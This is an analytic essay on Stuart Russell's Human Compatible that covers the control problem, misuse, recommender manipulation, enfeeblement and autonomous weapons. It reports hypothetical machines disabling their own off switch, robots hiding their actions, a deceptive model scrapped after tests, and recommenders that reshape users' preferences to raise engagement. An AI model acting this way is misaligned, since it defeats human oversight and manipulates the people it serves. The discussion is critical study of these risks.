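# Misuse, autonomous weapons and human enfeeblement in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

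## The book's main problem and the three risks beside it

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Russell calls this the problem of control, and most of the book explains it and proposes a solution. He also describes three dangers that would remain even if the solution worked. People could use obedient machines to spy on and manipulate one another, armies could build weapons that pick their own targets, and whole populations could lose their skills and independence by leaving everything to machines that work well.

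Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs its Center for Human-Compatible AI. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. Until 2013, worry about superhuman machines had come mostly from outside the field, and Russell says he became convinced only by that year that it belonged in the mainstream. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that he was still asking who stays in control as AI agents gain autonomy.

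Viking published *Human Compatible* in the United States in October 2019, and Allen Lane published it in Britain the same year. The 2023 reissue adds an afterword on the intervening years and keeps the page numbers of the ten chapters. Chapters 1 to 3 explain what intelligence is in people and machines, and how AI might progress. Chapters 4 to 6 cover what could go wrong and the arguments that there is nothing to worry about. In chapters 7 to 10, Russell sets out a different way of building machines.

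### The standard model and King Midas

Russell begins his diagnosis by arguing that AI researchers have counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. A machine has no objectives of its own, so people supply one and the machine optimises it. Russell calls this the standard model. It extends well beyond AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists design policies to maximise welfare.

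The trouble is that somebody has to write down the right objective completely. In the Greek legend, King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and he starved because that included his food and drink. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point about machines in 1960, after seeing a checkers program learn to outplay the man who wrote it. He wrote that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the purpose they really desire.

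Russell gives the everyday example of a self-driving car. If the car is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and takes the order literally, it will drive at 180 miles per hour and its passenger will go to prison. If the order also includes the speed limit, the car will accelerate and brake as hard as it can and swerve through the traffic to stay at the limit. Each fix leaves another gap, which is tolerable with cars because engineers can find most of the gaps in simulators and on test drives. A machine whose actions affect the whole world cannot be tested in advance this way. In one of the book's extreme cases, a machine with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

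Russell argues that we can't count on being able to switch a machine off, because a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine will reach almost any fixed objective more reliably if it keeps running, so a capable enough machine whose objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, even if nobody programmed it with an instinct for survival.

The argument becomes stronger only as machines become more capable, and so harder to stop and able to act on a larger scale. A weak machine with a bad objective is a nuisance, because its owner can stop it, correct the objective and try again.

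### Machines that do not know what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. In chapter 7 he offers designers three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. "Preferences" here cover entire lives as well as everyday tastes. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, the life you would choose, for whatever reason, is the one you prefer.

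Chapter 8 expresses the principles mathematically as an assistance game. The two players are a person with preferences and a machine whose job is to satisfy them without knowing what they are. The person's choices give the machine information about her preferences, and because she knows it is observing her, she can also choose in ways that teach it.

The case that matters most for control is the off-switch game. A robot called Robbie can book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. It does not know how much she would like the hotel. The value to her, once she has paid, could lie anywhere between −40 and +60, with every figure equally likely, so the average is +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If those were the only options, Robbie would book. But Robbie can also explain the plan, wait, and let Harriet switch it off. There is a 40 per cent chance that the hotel has negative value for her,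 in which case she stops the booking and gets 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that the value is positive, and then it averages +30. Waiting is therefore worth

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18,

which beats 10.

The numbers are only an illustration. If *u* is the plan's value to Harriet, acting at once is worth the average of *u*, and doing nothing is worth 0. Waiting is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), because Harriet lets good plans through and stops bad ones. That average is never lower than either alternative, and it is higher than both whenever *u* could be positive or negative. So a robot has a reason to leave the switch alone when it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad, but it gains nothing by waiting if it is certain of *u*.

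The proof assumes that Harriet knows what she wants and acts on it. If she sometimes stops good plans or allows bad ones, the robot has less reason to defer to her. Russell thinks this is right, and gives the example of a self-driving car that should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the freeway. It is more worrying when the erratic person is an adult. The robot can also become certain of the wrong value. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents, but the robot starts out certain that the value is between 25 and 75 cents. However long it observes her, it will end up certain that the value is 25 cents and stop asking.

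In October 2026, after OpenAI had scrapped a model that proved deceptive in tests, Russell gave The Information an interview, published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he regrets having used the word "alignment" in 2014. People take it to mean a machine that knows exactly what they want, a goal he calls unattainable. Despite the interview's title, his position is close to the book's, which proposed a machine that is uncertain about what people want and so keeps asking them.

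### A wrong objective, a bad user, and too much help

The car that took its orders literally and drove at 180 miles per hour was **misaligned**, meaning that it pursued an objective that differed from what its passenger wanted. If Russell's principles work, they remove this particular danger. A car built on them would allow for the passenger also wanting to arrive alive and stay out of prison, and would check when in doubt.

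A man might buy one of these better cars and have it follow his former wife home from work. The car works correctly. Its excellent model of his preferences, including his wish to keep a discreet distance, probably makes it better at following her. This is **misuse**, where people use a working machine to do harm.

A family next door uses the same car for every journey. Nobody means any harm, and every trip goes as the family wants. Twenty years later, none of the children can drive or read a map, and when the service fails, the family stays at home. This is **enfeeblement**, the gradual loss of human skill, understanding and independence as tasks pass to machines. Russell uses the car example only to explain misalignment, but the stalker and family examples resemble his cases in chapters 9 and 10.

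One could reply that a properly designed car would refuse to help the stalker, because the principles cover *human* preferences and his former wife has preferences too. Russell takes this up in chapter 9, where he imagines a robot loyal only to its owner. It delays another person's plane to free the owner's evening, and if she cared nothing for others, it might also steal money from online bank accounts for her. He doubts that laws would contain such a robot, since it would find loopholes or break the rules without being detected. He concludes that machines must give weight to everybody's preferences. Such machines may be hard to sell. 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast interview from the year after the book, includes a summary by the host with the objection that a machine that went off to help worse-off strangers would probably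 not be popular with customers. And a person with bad intentions can always look for, or build, a machine that gives less weight to other people's preferences.

Enfeeblement is a similar case. Russell argued in the same interview that people do not, in the long run, want to become dependent, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes decline to help, much as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. In theory, then, avoiding enfeeblement is one more preference for the machine to respect. In practice, the owner can overrule the machine or buy one that refuses less often. Whether a solution to the control problem also covers misuse and enfeeblement therefore depends on which machines people choose to build and buy. The off-switch game starts after that choice, with Robbie already built and well designed.

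The categories overlap, and Russell does not always divide them in the same way. In chapter 1, he presents content-selection algorithms, the software that chooses what each user of a platform sees, as a case of misalignment. Companies set them to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that the algorithms did so partly by changing users to make them more predictable. In chapter 4, he includes the same algorithms among the misuses, as an example of how software can learn to influence one person at a time. He also classifies enfeeblement as misuse in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay that restates the book's argument, where he says that misuse "is not limited to evil masterminds".

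The distinction is still useful because the remedies have little in common. Misalignment calls for a different way of designing machines. Russell looks to regulation and policing to counter misuse, and he thinks the answer to enfeeblement is cultural rather than technical.

### How much room the other risks get

Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", fills pages 103 to 131, about 11 per cent of the book's 256 pages of main text, and even this overstates the attention that misuse receives. Surveillance, the control of behaviour and false information take up about seven pages. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, get about three, including a brief mention of the small armed drones known as Slaughterbots. The longest stretch, some eleven pages, is about jobs. The rest covers humanoid robots, algorithmic bias and the transfer of decisions about people to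 machines, and ends with workers who serve systems they no longer understand, which is already close to enfeeblement.

Chapters 5 to 9, by comparison, cover the control problem, the debate over it and the proposed remedy in 114 pages. Page counts are a crude measure of importance. Russell opens chapter 4 by predicting that new misuses will probably make it out of date before it is published, and he asks readers to treat it as a call to act. Still, the control problem is clearly the book's main subject.

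Russell returns to misuse and enfeeblement at the end of the book, in Chapter 10, "Problem Solved?". He first imagines that the answer is yes, and that people have provably beneficial machines, keep control of them and enjoy a golden age. The next paragraph begins "Or perhaps not." He warns that villains may get round the safeguards, and that if humanity survives the villains it may slowly enfeeble itself. After several pages on beneficial machines and governance, he comes back to these two dangers in the last four pages of the chapter, 253 to 256, with a little over a page on misuse and the rest on enfeeblement.

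The meaning of misuse changes between chapters 4 and 10. Chapter 4 is about people using working machines to do harm. In chapter 10, Russell thinks the greater danger from a "Dr. Evil" is that the scheme will *fail*, because the villain has ignored the rules of safe design and loses control of a badly built machine. This is the control problem again, caused by someone who didn't use the solution. Enfeeblement has no such link to bad design, since the machines may work perfectly throughout.

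Russell has repeated the concession elsewhere. The slides for his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* present provably beneficial AI as possible and desirable, then end with "Problems of misuse and overuse are completely unsolved". In *If We Succeed* he expects economic incentives to favour rigorous safety standards, but he is less hopeful about enforcing them because the world has done so badly against malware.

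His more recent warnings about misuse are blunter. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to the Estonian broadcaster ERR about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He said that within a year these models could become powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, because users can remove the safeguards and use the models to create biological weapons. Nobody can contain such software once it has spread. He also recommended machines that stay uncertain about their goals, as he had in 2019, but for the weapons he proposed a security lock that manufacturers would build into the chips and that no user could remove.

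## What the book argues about surveillance, behaviour control and crime

Chapter 4 begins with the Stasi, the East German secret police, which kept files on most of the country's households, read letters, listened to phone calls and hid cameras in flats and hotels. It preferred to destroy dissidents psychologically rather than imprison or execute them. This took a huge amount of labour. Russell cites estimates, at the top of the range, that more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants. Historians who count only registered informants arrive at a few per cent or less, which is still a lot of people. The files ran to an estimated twenty billion pages, and he thinks the information was becoming too much for any human organisation to process.

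Labour limits this kind of surveillance. Watching one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working 40 hours each. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants, so full coverage would have needed some 67 million watchers, and the Stasi had to choose its targets. Software that can follow speech, text and video has no such limit, because watching each extra person takes only computing time. Russell writes that in a state that adopts it for control, every citizen will in effect have a personal Stasi operative at all hours.

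Russell thinks freer countries have also gone some way towards mass surveillance. Companies collect and sell data on purchases, browsing, electricity use, calls, jobs and health. Phones and connected cars reveal their owners' locations, and street cameras recognise faces. Once software combines these records, they give a fairly complete picture of how a person lives, whom she likes and how she will vote.

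### Blackmail, tailored messages and fakes

The next step after surveillance is to use what it reveals to change what people do. Russell's crudest example is automated blackmail. A system detects something you would rather hide and writes to you demanding as much money as you are likely to pay. A government or spy agency could demand cooperation instead. Blackmail for money suits reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn the highest reward, because each payment is a numerical reward. The program can try different sums, threats and deadlines on thousands of victims and keep whatever brings in the most. When Russell suggested in early 2015 that such systems might soon be feasible, a computer security expert told him they were already in use.

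The one system Russell names supports his account of automated blackmail less than it seems to. He calls Delilah, malware that came to light in July 2016, the first blackmail bot to get wide publicity. His source, the Gartner analyst Litan (2016), describes something much less automatic in *Have you met Delilah?*. She reported that victims picked up the program from adult and gaming sites. It then gathered information about their families and workplaces and could film them through their webcams. But working out which victims were worth extorting still took "a high level of human involvement", and criminals who lacked the skills could hire someone else to do the manipulation. The webcam function also produced error messages, and infected screens froze for ten seconds at a time.

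Delilah also had a narrower purpose than extracting money. The Register's *Extortion trojan watches until crims find you doing something dodgy* (2016) describes it as code for forcing people to steal data from their employers, and says only a closed circle of criminals had it. The press reports all go back to one Israeli firm, Diskin Advanced Technologies. SC Media's *Delilah trojan seeks company weaknesses through insiders*, for instance, relies on the Gartner post, which relies on Diskin. Delilah automated the spying and left the blackmail to people, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it learned from its victims' payments. The parts still to be automated were choosing a target and writing to that person persuasively, which language models have since become good at.

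A subtler method is to change what people believe. Advertisers and propagandists have always done this, but Russell argues that they had to work with crowds and wait for results. An AI system can track what one person reads, estimate what she already knows, and write the message most likely to persuade her without arousing disbelief. It can then see whether she opened the message, how long she spent on it and which links she followed, and use this information to write the next one. A later section covers experiments on how effective tailored messages are with real people.

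Deepfakes, realistic synthetic recordings of real people, add false evidence to false arguments. Russell predicted that making one would soon take little more than a verbal description, and he imagines a fake phone video of Senator X taking a bribe from a cocaine dealer. He worries that such a video could leave people with unshakeable beliefs about events that never happened. Bot armies give one operator millions of false identities. They can drown out real people in a debate and damage markets such as eBay, Taobao and Amazon, where strangers rely on reviews to trust each other.

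### Governments that score their citizens

A government that can measure behaviour can also reward and punish it directly. Russell describes an argument for doing so that would tempt an official with an engineer's outlook. The country would be better off if everyone behaved well, had a patriotic attitude and contributed to progress. Technology can measure all three, so everyone will be better off under a system that scores people and rewards or punishes them accordingly. Such a system treats citizens as reinforcement learning algorithms and trains them to maximise an objective the state has chosen.

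Russell first objects that outward harmony may hide the misery of living under constant monitoring and coercion. Scoring people's behaviour also ruins the acts it rewards. If visiting a sick friend in hospital earns points, the visit means no more than stopping at a red light, and the friend knows it. Eventually people may only dimly remember that anyone used to do such things out of kindness.

His next objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. In the book's notes he gives the example of American college rankings, which used professors' salaries as a sign of their quality. Universities competed on salaries, which benefited professors but not the students who paid. A state that scores virtue will likewise get people who are good at earning high scores. Russell connects this to the standard model of AI, since officials who rely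 on such scores make Midas's mistake of treating a stated objective as the real one. Finally, he argues that even an accurate single scale of virtue is wrong, because a successful society may need people who contribute in many different ways.

These arguments are good ones against a well-meaning government, but they have less force against a ruler who wants only outward obedience. Such a ruler may not care that the kindness is fake or that everyone has become the same. Goodhart's law is also a weaker objection, because public silence is easy to measure and is exactly what he wants. The remaining argument, that people would be miserable, matters to the citizens but perhaps not to him.

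### A right to mental security

In response to false information, Russell suggests adding a right to mental security, the right to live in a largely true information environment, to Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which already gives everyone a right to security of person. People tend to believe their eyes and ears and to trust family, friends, teachers and some of the media. They don't expect politicians or used-car dealers to tell the truth, but they still have trouble believing how brazenly some of them lie.

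Russell admits that the proposal conflicts with another right. Article 19 of the same declaration protects the freedom to impart information through any medium and across any frontier, and it makes no exception for false information, so anyone in the world may lie to you. Democracies have been reluctant to ban lies, and some constitutions don't allow it, for the good reason that a government with the power to ban lies also has power over speech. Russell thinks democracies have relied too much on the hope that truth wins in the end, but he has no easy substitute. Germany's Network Enforcement Act requires platforms to take down hate speech and fake news, and he reports that critics call it unworkable and undemocratic. It also penalises only the platform, not the person who posted the lie.

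Most of Russell's remedies therefore try to help people recognise the truth without giving the state the job of deciding it. Fact-checking sites are one tool, although liars can set up their own. The underlying difficulty is that reputation is circular, because people trust a source when other trusted sources vouch for it. If enough false information gets into this loop, nobody can tell which sources deserved the trust. One solution is to add sources that are as close to certain as possible. Notaries serve this purpose for property records, and in the City of London the Worshipful Company of Scriveners has done so since 1373. Russell would like fact-checkers to have similar standards, qualifications and licences.

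He also wants to deter lying. Some hotel sites accept reviews only from guests who have paid for a room, and their ratings are much less biased than those on sites open to everyone, because a fraudulent reviewer has to pay for a night's stay. He is more cautious about legal penalties, since no one wants a Ministry of Truth. Still, many countries and American states forbid recording a phone call without permission, and he thinks they could at least punish people who fabricate recordings of real people. He is hopeful partly because hardly anyone, whatever their politics, knowingly wants to be lied to, and because news outlets that value their reputations have a reason to adopt codes of conduct.

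Mental security, defined this way, would not cover everything in the chapter. A feed could push a reader towards a political extreme just by choosing which accurate stories to show, even if a notary had certified every one. But in chapter 10 Russell expects a rule that would cover this case by prohibiting software designs that consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behaviour.

### Algorithms that change their users

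Russell begins his case against content-selection algorithms in chapter 1, where he claims that they get more clicks by making their users more predictable. He says people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how this could pay. Suppose an algorithm has 100 rounds with a user, who clicks on neutral items 30 per cent of the time. If it shows nothing else, it can expect 30 clicks. She clicks on partisan items only 20 per cent of the time, so at first they are a poor choice. But after twenty of them she has become a partisan, and from then on she clicks on them 60 per cent of the time. If the algorithm shows partisan items throughout, it can expect

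20 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.6 = 4 + 48 = 52 clicks.

An algorithm that plans only one step ahead compares 30 per cent with 20 per cent and chooses the neutral item every time, which leaves the user unchanged. An algorithm that plans for all 100 rounds takes a loss in the first twenty and changes her. The partisan strategy gets ahead by the 27th round, so any algorithm that can plan 27 rounds ahead does better by following it.

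Russell makes a similar distinction in a note. He writes that a simple algorithm that learns from past examples may not change its users, but reinforcement learning will if the algorithm keeps track of the user's state, even just through a record of past interactions. The simple algorithm can also change users if a company puts it inside A/B testing, where the company tries two versions on different users and keeps the more successful one. Suppose one version happens to show more partisan items, and after 100 rounds it has 52 clicks per user while the other has 30. The company keeps the more partisan version, and neither the company nor the algorithm has to plan anything for this to happen.

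This process requires no understanding of people. In chapter 5 Russell says the algorithms do not even know, in any meaningful sense, that humans exist. He expects more capable machines to do the same thing deliberately. You can change someone's behaviour by changing her circumstances, for instance by paying her or pointing a gun at her, or by changing what she expects and wants. The second is much easier for a computer, which is in contact with her for hours a day and controls much of what she reads and watches. A computer told to reduce energy use might gradually persuade people to have fewer children.

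The mechanism is easier to defend than Russell's claims about the damage it causes. In chapter 1 he lists its consequences as a resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract behind the world's democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He allows that humans helped the algorithms. In his note to the passage, he explains which algorithms would have the effect but cites no study connecting them to any of these events.

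### Simulations of preference change

Three years later, Russell and three co-authors simulated the mechanism in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan et al., 2022). They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. They made users choose less randomly at 80 and 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more engagement from anyone whose tastes moved there. Users also adapted to what they saw, and their tastes drifted towards those that would be satisfied by the content they had come to expect.

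A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement moved users far from their original tastes and bunched them together. A recommender that looked only one step ahead moved them in the same way, though much less. This second result qualifies the click example, in which the one-step algorithm left the user unchanged. The partisan items in that example started at a disadvantage. If users had clicked on them 35 per cent of the time from the beginning, the one-step algorithm would have shown them too and changed the user by accident.

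Carroll and colleagues then scored the recommended items against users' original tastes and against the tastes users would have formed by looking at random content. They also trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users away from either standard.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes formed on random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
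| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender easily achieves the highest engagement, the measure a company would normally look at. But judged by the preferences users started with, what it showed them had no value. The penalty largely fixes this but reduces engagement by nearly 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

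They also found that a model trained only on past recommendations and clicks could predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. In principle, a platform could use this to check for the problem before releasing the recommender. But they tested the method only on simulated users, and it depends on assumptions about how tastes lead to clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, credit Russell with raising the concern and define it precisely. A recommender exploits user tampering if it ever makes a recommendation that it would not make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The planner in the click example meets this definition, because it would then never show a partisan item. A one-step recommender that changes people by accident generally does not meet it, although its users may change just as much.

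Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation resembles the click example. A recommender made 30 suggestions to each user, each drawn from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five types of user; the "strong left" user, for instance, had a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. Based on some research on social media, they assumed that people who see a lot of material from the other side become more attached to their own.

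The recommender learned to use this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more responsive to later left-wing articles. It exploited every type of user except the centrist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why the problem is hard to remove. Many proposed ways to stop a machine from tampering with its own reward work only if a person's hidden preferences don't influence what the machine observes. A recommender learns from clicks, which depend on preferences, so meeting this condition would remove the information that makes the recommender useful. Rewarding the recommender according to a model of what the user originally liked would prevent the manipulation, but a user who sincerely became interested in politics would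 keep getting recommendations based on her old interests.

Russell discusses this dilemma in chapter 9. A machine can't treat human preferences as untouchable, because any useful machine changes people's experiences and so changes what they want. He suggests that machines should learn which *processes* of change a person accepts. Someone might be happy to let travel or a lively intellectual community change her mind, without knowing in advance how her views would shift. Carroll and colleagues used random content as their standard, which is a crude approximation of such a process.

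Both teams designed their simulated users to be open to manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may be different. The simulations therefore give good evidence that this kind of learning will find and exploit a weakness if people have it. Field data are needed to show whether people do have it and whether real feeds have exploited it.

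### Misuse or misalignment?

Russell treats social media feeds as misalignment in chapter 1 and as misuse in chapter 4, and both can be right, depending on what the operator wanted. A feed is misaligned if the company wanted only clicks and the algorithm also turned users into extremists, whereas a propagandist who uses the same software to produce extremists is misusing it. In an intermediate case, the company discovers this effect and keeps running the feed because the clicks are profitable, which makes the result harder to call an accident even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

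The distinction affects which remedies could help. A penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues tested would be useful to a company that wanted to avoid changing its users, but a propagandist would leave it out or reverse it to reward the change.

### Whose preferences does the machine serve?

The machines that Russell wants to build can also be misused. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for permission because its owner knows better than it does whether a plan is good *for her*. If the owner is a blackmailer, a robot that is unsure which of several victims he wants to target will describe its plan and wait for his approval. It is still safe, humble and easy to switch off, but its calculation does not include the victim's interests.

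Russell rejects robots that are loyal only to their owners. Under strict liability, the owner or manufacturer would be liable for whatever the robot did, much as a dog's owner is liable when it bites a child. He thinks this would only give the robot a reason to hide what it had done. Even a law-abiding robot would be unpleasant, he argues, because it would jump the queue at the supermarket and walk past someone having a heart attack to keep its owner's ice cream from melting. A robot with a sadistic owner would be the worst, because it would look for ways to hurt people and then report back for its owner's enjoyment.

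His alternative is a machine that counts everyone's preferences, but counting everyone equally is not enough. Russell uses a simple model with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice's overall satisfaction is her own wellbeing, *a*, plus a caring factor *c* times Bob's wellbeing, *b*. Suppose that Bob cares only about himself. A machine that adds up their satisfaction will then maximise

(*a* + *cb*) + *b* = *a* + (1 + *c*)*b*.

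If Alice is kind, *c* is positive and Bob's wellbeing counts for extra. If she mildly dislikes him and *c* is −0.5, his wellbeing counts for half. If she hates him and *c* is −2, the last term becomes −*b*, and the machine does better by making Bob worse off to satisfy Alice, even though it gives equal weight to both people's satisfaction.

To prevent this, Russell would have the machine leave malicious preferences out of the sum. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that goodwill towards one person can never oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Russell calls this putting a cautious thumb on the scales of justice, and he recognises that it is hard to decide which other preferences to exclude. Envy and pride have much the same mathematical effect as sadism, since an envious person also gains when his neighbour loses, but they are far more common and may be bound up with self-respect.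 It is also hard to tell a person who cares a lot about others but is envious from one who cares only a little.

Even if someone solved that problem, the filter would protect Bob only while it stayed in the machine. The manufacturer installs it, but Alice has every reason to remove it or to buy from a manufacturer that leaves it out.

### Criminals, rogue states and policing

The short passage on misuse in chapter 10 is about people who take the filter out. Russell expects criminals, terrorists and rogue nations to evade any rules on the design of intelligent machines so that they can control weapons or plan crimes. He still thinks rules are worth having, since countries have laws against murder even though people break them, but evasion creates a serious policing problem. He worries more about villains losing control of their own machines than about crimes that succeed.

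This ranking makes sense for machines that are more capable than people. An uncontrolled one could threaten everybody, whereas a villain who stayed in control would presumably want to keep some of the world intact. The ranking is less convincing for weaker machines, where the danger is that a scheme will succeed, as with the automated blackmailer of chapter 4 or the biological attacks that Russell warned about in 2026 when he discussed open-weight models. The argument that a project is suicidal will also deter only people who believe it.

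Russell is pessimistic about policing malicious AI. He argues that society was already losing to ordinary cybercrime, citing a report of over two billion victims and costs of about $600 billion a year, and that more intelligent malware would be much harder to defeat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have proposed using beneficial superintelligent machines to find and destroy malicious ones. Russell agrees that people should use whatever tools they have, but he is not reassured by the thought of humans huddled in bunkers while superintelligences fight overhead, even if some are on our side. He would much rather stop malicious AI early.

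Both plans depend on how far ahead the defenders are. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity, where a contest between good and bad machines is most likely to start. A defender with the best closed model is therefore months ahead, which may be long enough to find and fix particular weaknesses. But criminals can catch up by waiting for the next release, which makes early prevention very difficult.

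As a first step, Russell recommends an international campaign against cybercrime, including an expansion of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty whose members agree to outlaw certain computer crimes and help one another investigate them. He hopes the campaign could serve as a template for later efforts to prevent uncontrolled AI, and teach people to think of building such AI as they would of creating a pandemic organism.

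The convention would need a lot of work to serve as a template. It requires members to outlaw making or distributing programs designed primarily for offences such as breaking into computers, but a general-purpose model that can write malware is not designed primarily for that. Russia and China have never joined. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a broader cybercrime convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Like the earlier convention, it deals with crimes and the sharing of evidence. Neither treaty has rules for building AI systems safely, which Russell's proposal needs most, so governments would have to write them from scratch.

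## What the book argues about autonomous weapons, and the film Slaughterbots

Russell had been campaigning against autonomous weapons for six years when *Human Compatible* appeared, and in three pages of chapter 4 he condenses the case he had already made to diplomats, officers and the public. He begins by rejecting the comparison with the Terminator. Newspapers often illustrate articles on "killer robots" with pictures from those films, which suggest that the danger is a conscious, evil humanoid that wants to take over the world. Russell complains that even the German government made this mistake when it stated that a weapon must be able to develop self-awareness to count as autonomous, which he finds as senseless as saying that a missile must fly faster than light to count as a missile.

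Russell compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. A person gives the program the mission of winning, and the program then decides where to move and which enemy pieces to take. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay for the journal Issues in Science and Technology, he adds that a chess program soon reaches positions nobody has ever seen. A weapon likewise acts on what its camera detects, which the person who launched it could not have known. That person may have chosen only a place and a type of target.

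The chess comparison explains autonomy well but makes the task look too easy, because a chess program never has to work out which pieces are the enemy's. Felix Choussat's *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* (2026) explains that drone warfare still depends on human pilots mainly because machines have trouble telling friends from enemies among camouflage and decoys. Russell worries most about attackers who don't mind killing the wrong people, and they can ignore much of this difficulty.

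Russell's clearest example of an existing autonomous weapon is Israel's Harop, a loitering munition. This flying bomb can search an area for up to six hours for anything that meets its criterion, such as emitting an anti-aircraft battery's radar signal or looking like a tank, and then destroy it. Russell argues that engineers could go from building weapons that hunt tanks to building ones that hunt people "in fairly short order", since they already had all the component technologies. A small flying weapon could attack anyone of a certain age, sex or skin colour, or one particular person whose face it recognised.

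In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell guessed that a wartime crash programme to build such weapons would take less than two years, partly because they need to work only half the time, whereas a self-driving car has to work almost always. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners had estimated that the weapons were 20 to 30 years away. But Russell's best-known critic, Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, agrees with him that the technology exists, though they disagree about what people will do with it.

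### Two weak citations

*Human Compatible* credits the United Nations with defining autonomous weapons as systems that "locate, select, and eliminate human targets without human intervention", but the UN had no agreed definition. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), a Washington think tank, reported after a UN meeting that governments and campaigners understood the term in incompatible ways. Some thought existing weapons qualified, while Britain argued that autonomous weapons did not exist and might never do so.

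The 2022 essay gives a different "UN definition", which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A UN expert, Christof Heyns, used nearly the same words in a 2013 report, and the Pentagon had used them in 2012, but UN member states had not adopted them. The book's definition applies only to weapons that hunt people, so it would exclude the Harop, which Russell describes as hunting radars and tanks. The 2022 definition includes the Harop, but also missile defences, which Russell does not want to ban. He exempts them by saying that they are autonomous but not lethal, because they shoot at missiles.

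The other weak spot is hearsay: Russell writes "I'm told" that the Swiss defence department has built and tested a real weapon of the kind he describes, and found it feasible and lethal. The test that Switzerland made public was narrower. In April 2018 the government's Drones and Robotics Centre set off a very small explosive charge against a model of a human head, and concluded that a victim would have little chance of surviving. This shows that a tiny charge can kill, but it is no evidence that a machine could find its victim unaided, or that thousands could do so together. If Russell's informant meant this test, the book overstates what it showed.

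### Why scale matters most

Russell thinks it fairly obvious that nobody should build machines that decide to kill people, but he doubts that this will sway governments seeking a military advantage. In 2016 the US Air Force released 103 small drones from three fighter jets and announced that they had shared "one distributed brain". The manager of another American programme said its drones would hunt in packs, like wolves. So Russell hopes to appeal to self-interest by arguing that autonomous weapons are scalable weapons of mass destruction.

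A process is scalable if you can do a million times more of it by buying a million times more hardware. Google answers billions of searches a day without employing millions of people to answer them. Autonomous weapons are scalable because, unlike rifles or piloted drones, they don't need a person for every unit in use. "Once you turn over the ability to kill to the machine," Russell told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want."

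Suppose an attacker wants to fly 10,000 drones at once. If each drone needs its own pilot, he must find about 10,000 trained people willing to take part. If the drones are autonomous and one person can prepare and launch 200 of them (an invented figure), he needs 50 people. Doubling the attack would then take another 50 people instead of another 10,000 pilots.

If defences stop a share *d* of the *N* drones launched, though, only *N*(1 − *d*) get through, and that number is very sensitive to *d*.

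| Share stopped | Arrivals from 10,000 launched | Launches needed for 1,000 arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000,000 |

In an attack by 10,000 drones, even a defence that stops 90 per cent would let 1,000 through, which would be a massacre. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent would let 10 through, enough for a handful of murders, and the attacker would need to send a million drones for 1,000 to get through.

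The last column also gives the number of pilots he would need for a piloted attack. As defences improve from 75 to 99 per cent, an attacker with piloted drones has to find 96,000 more pilots, while one with autonomous drones only has to buy more drones. Moderately good defences therefore make autonomy more attractive to an attacker, and only very good ones make the hardware too expensive.

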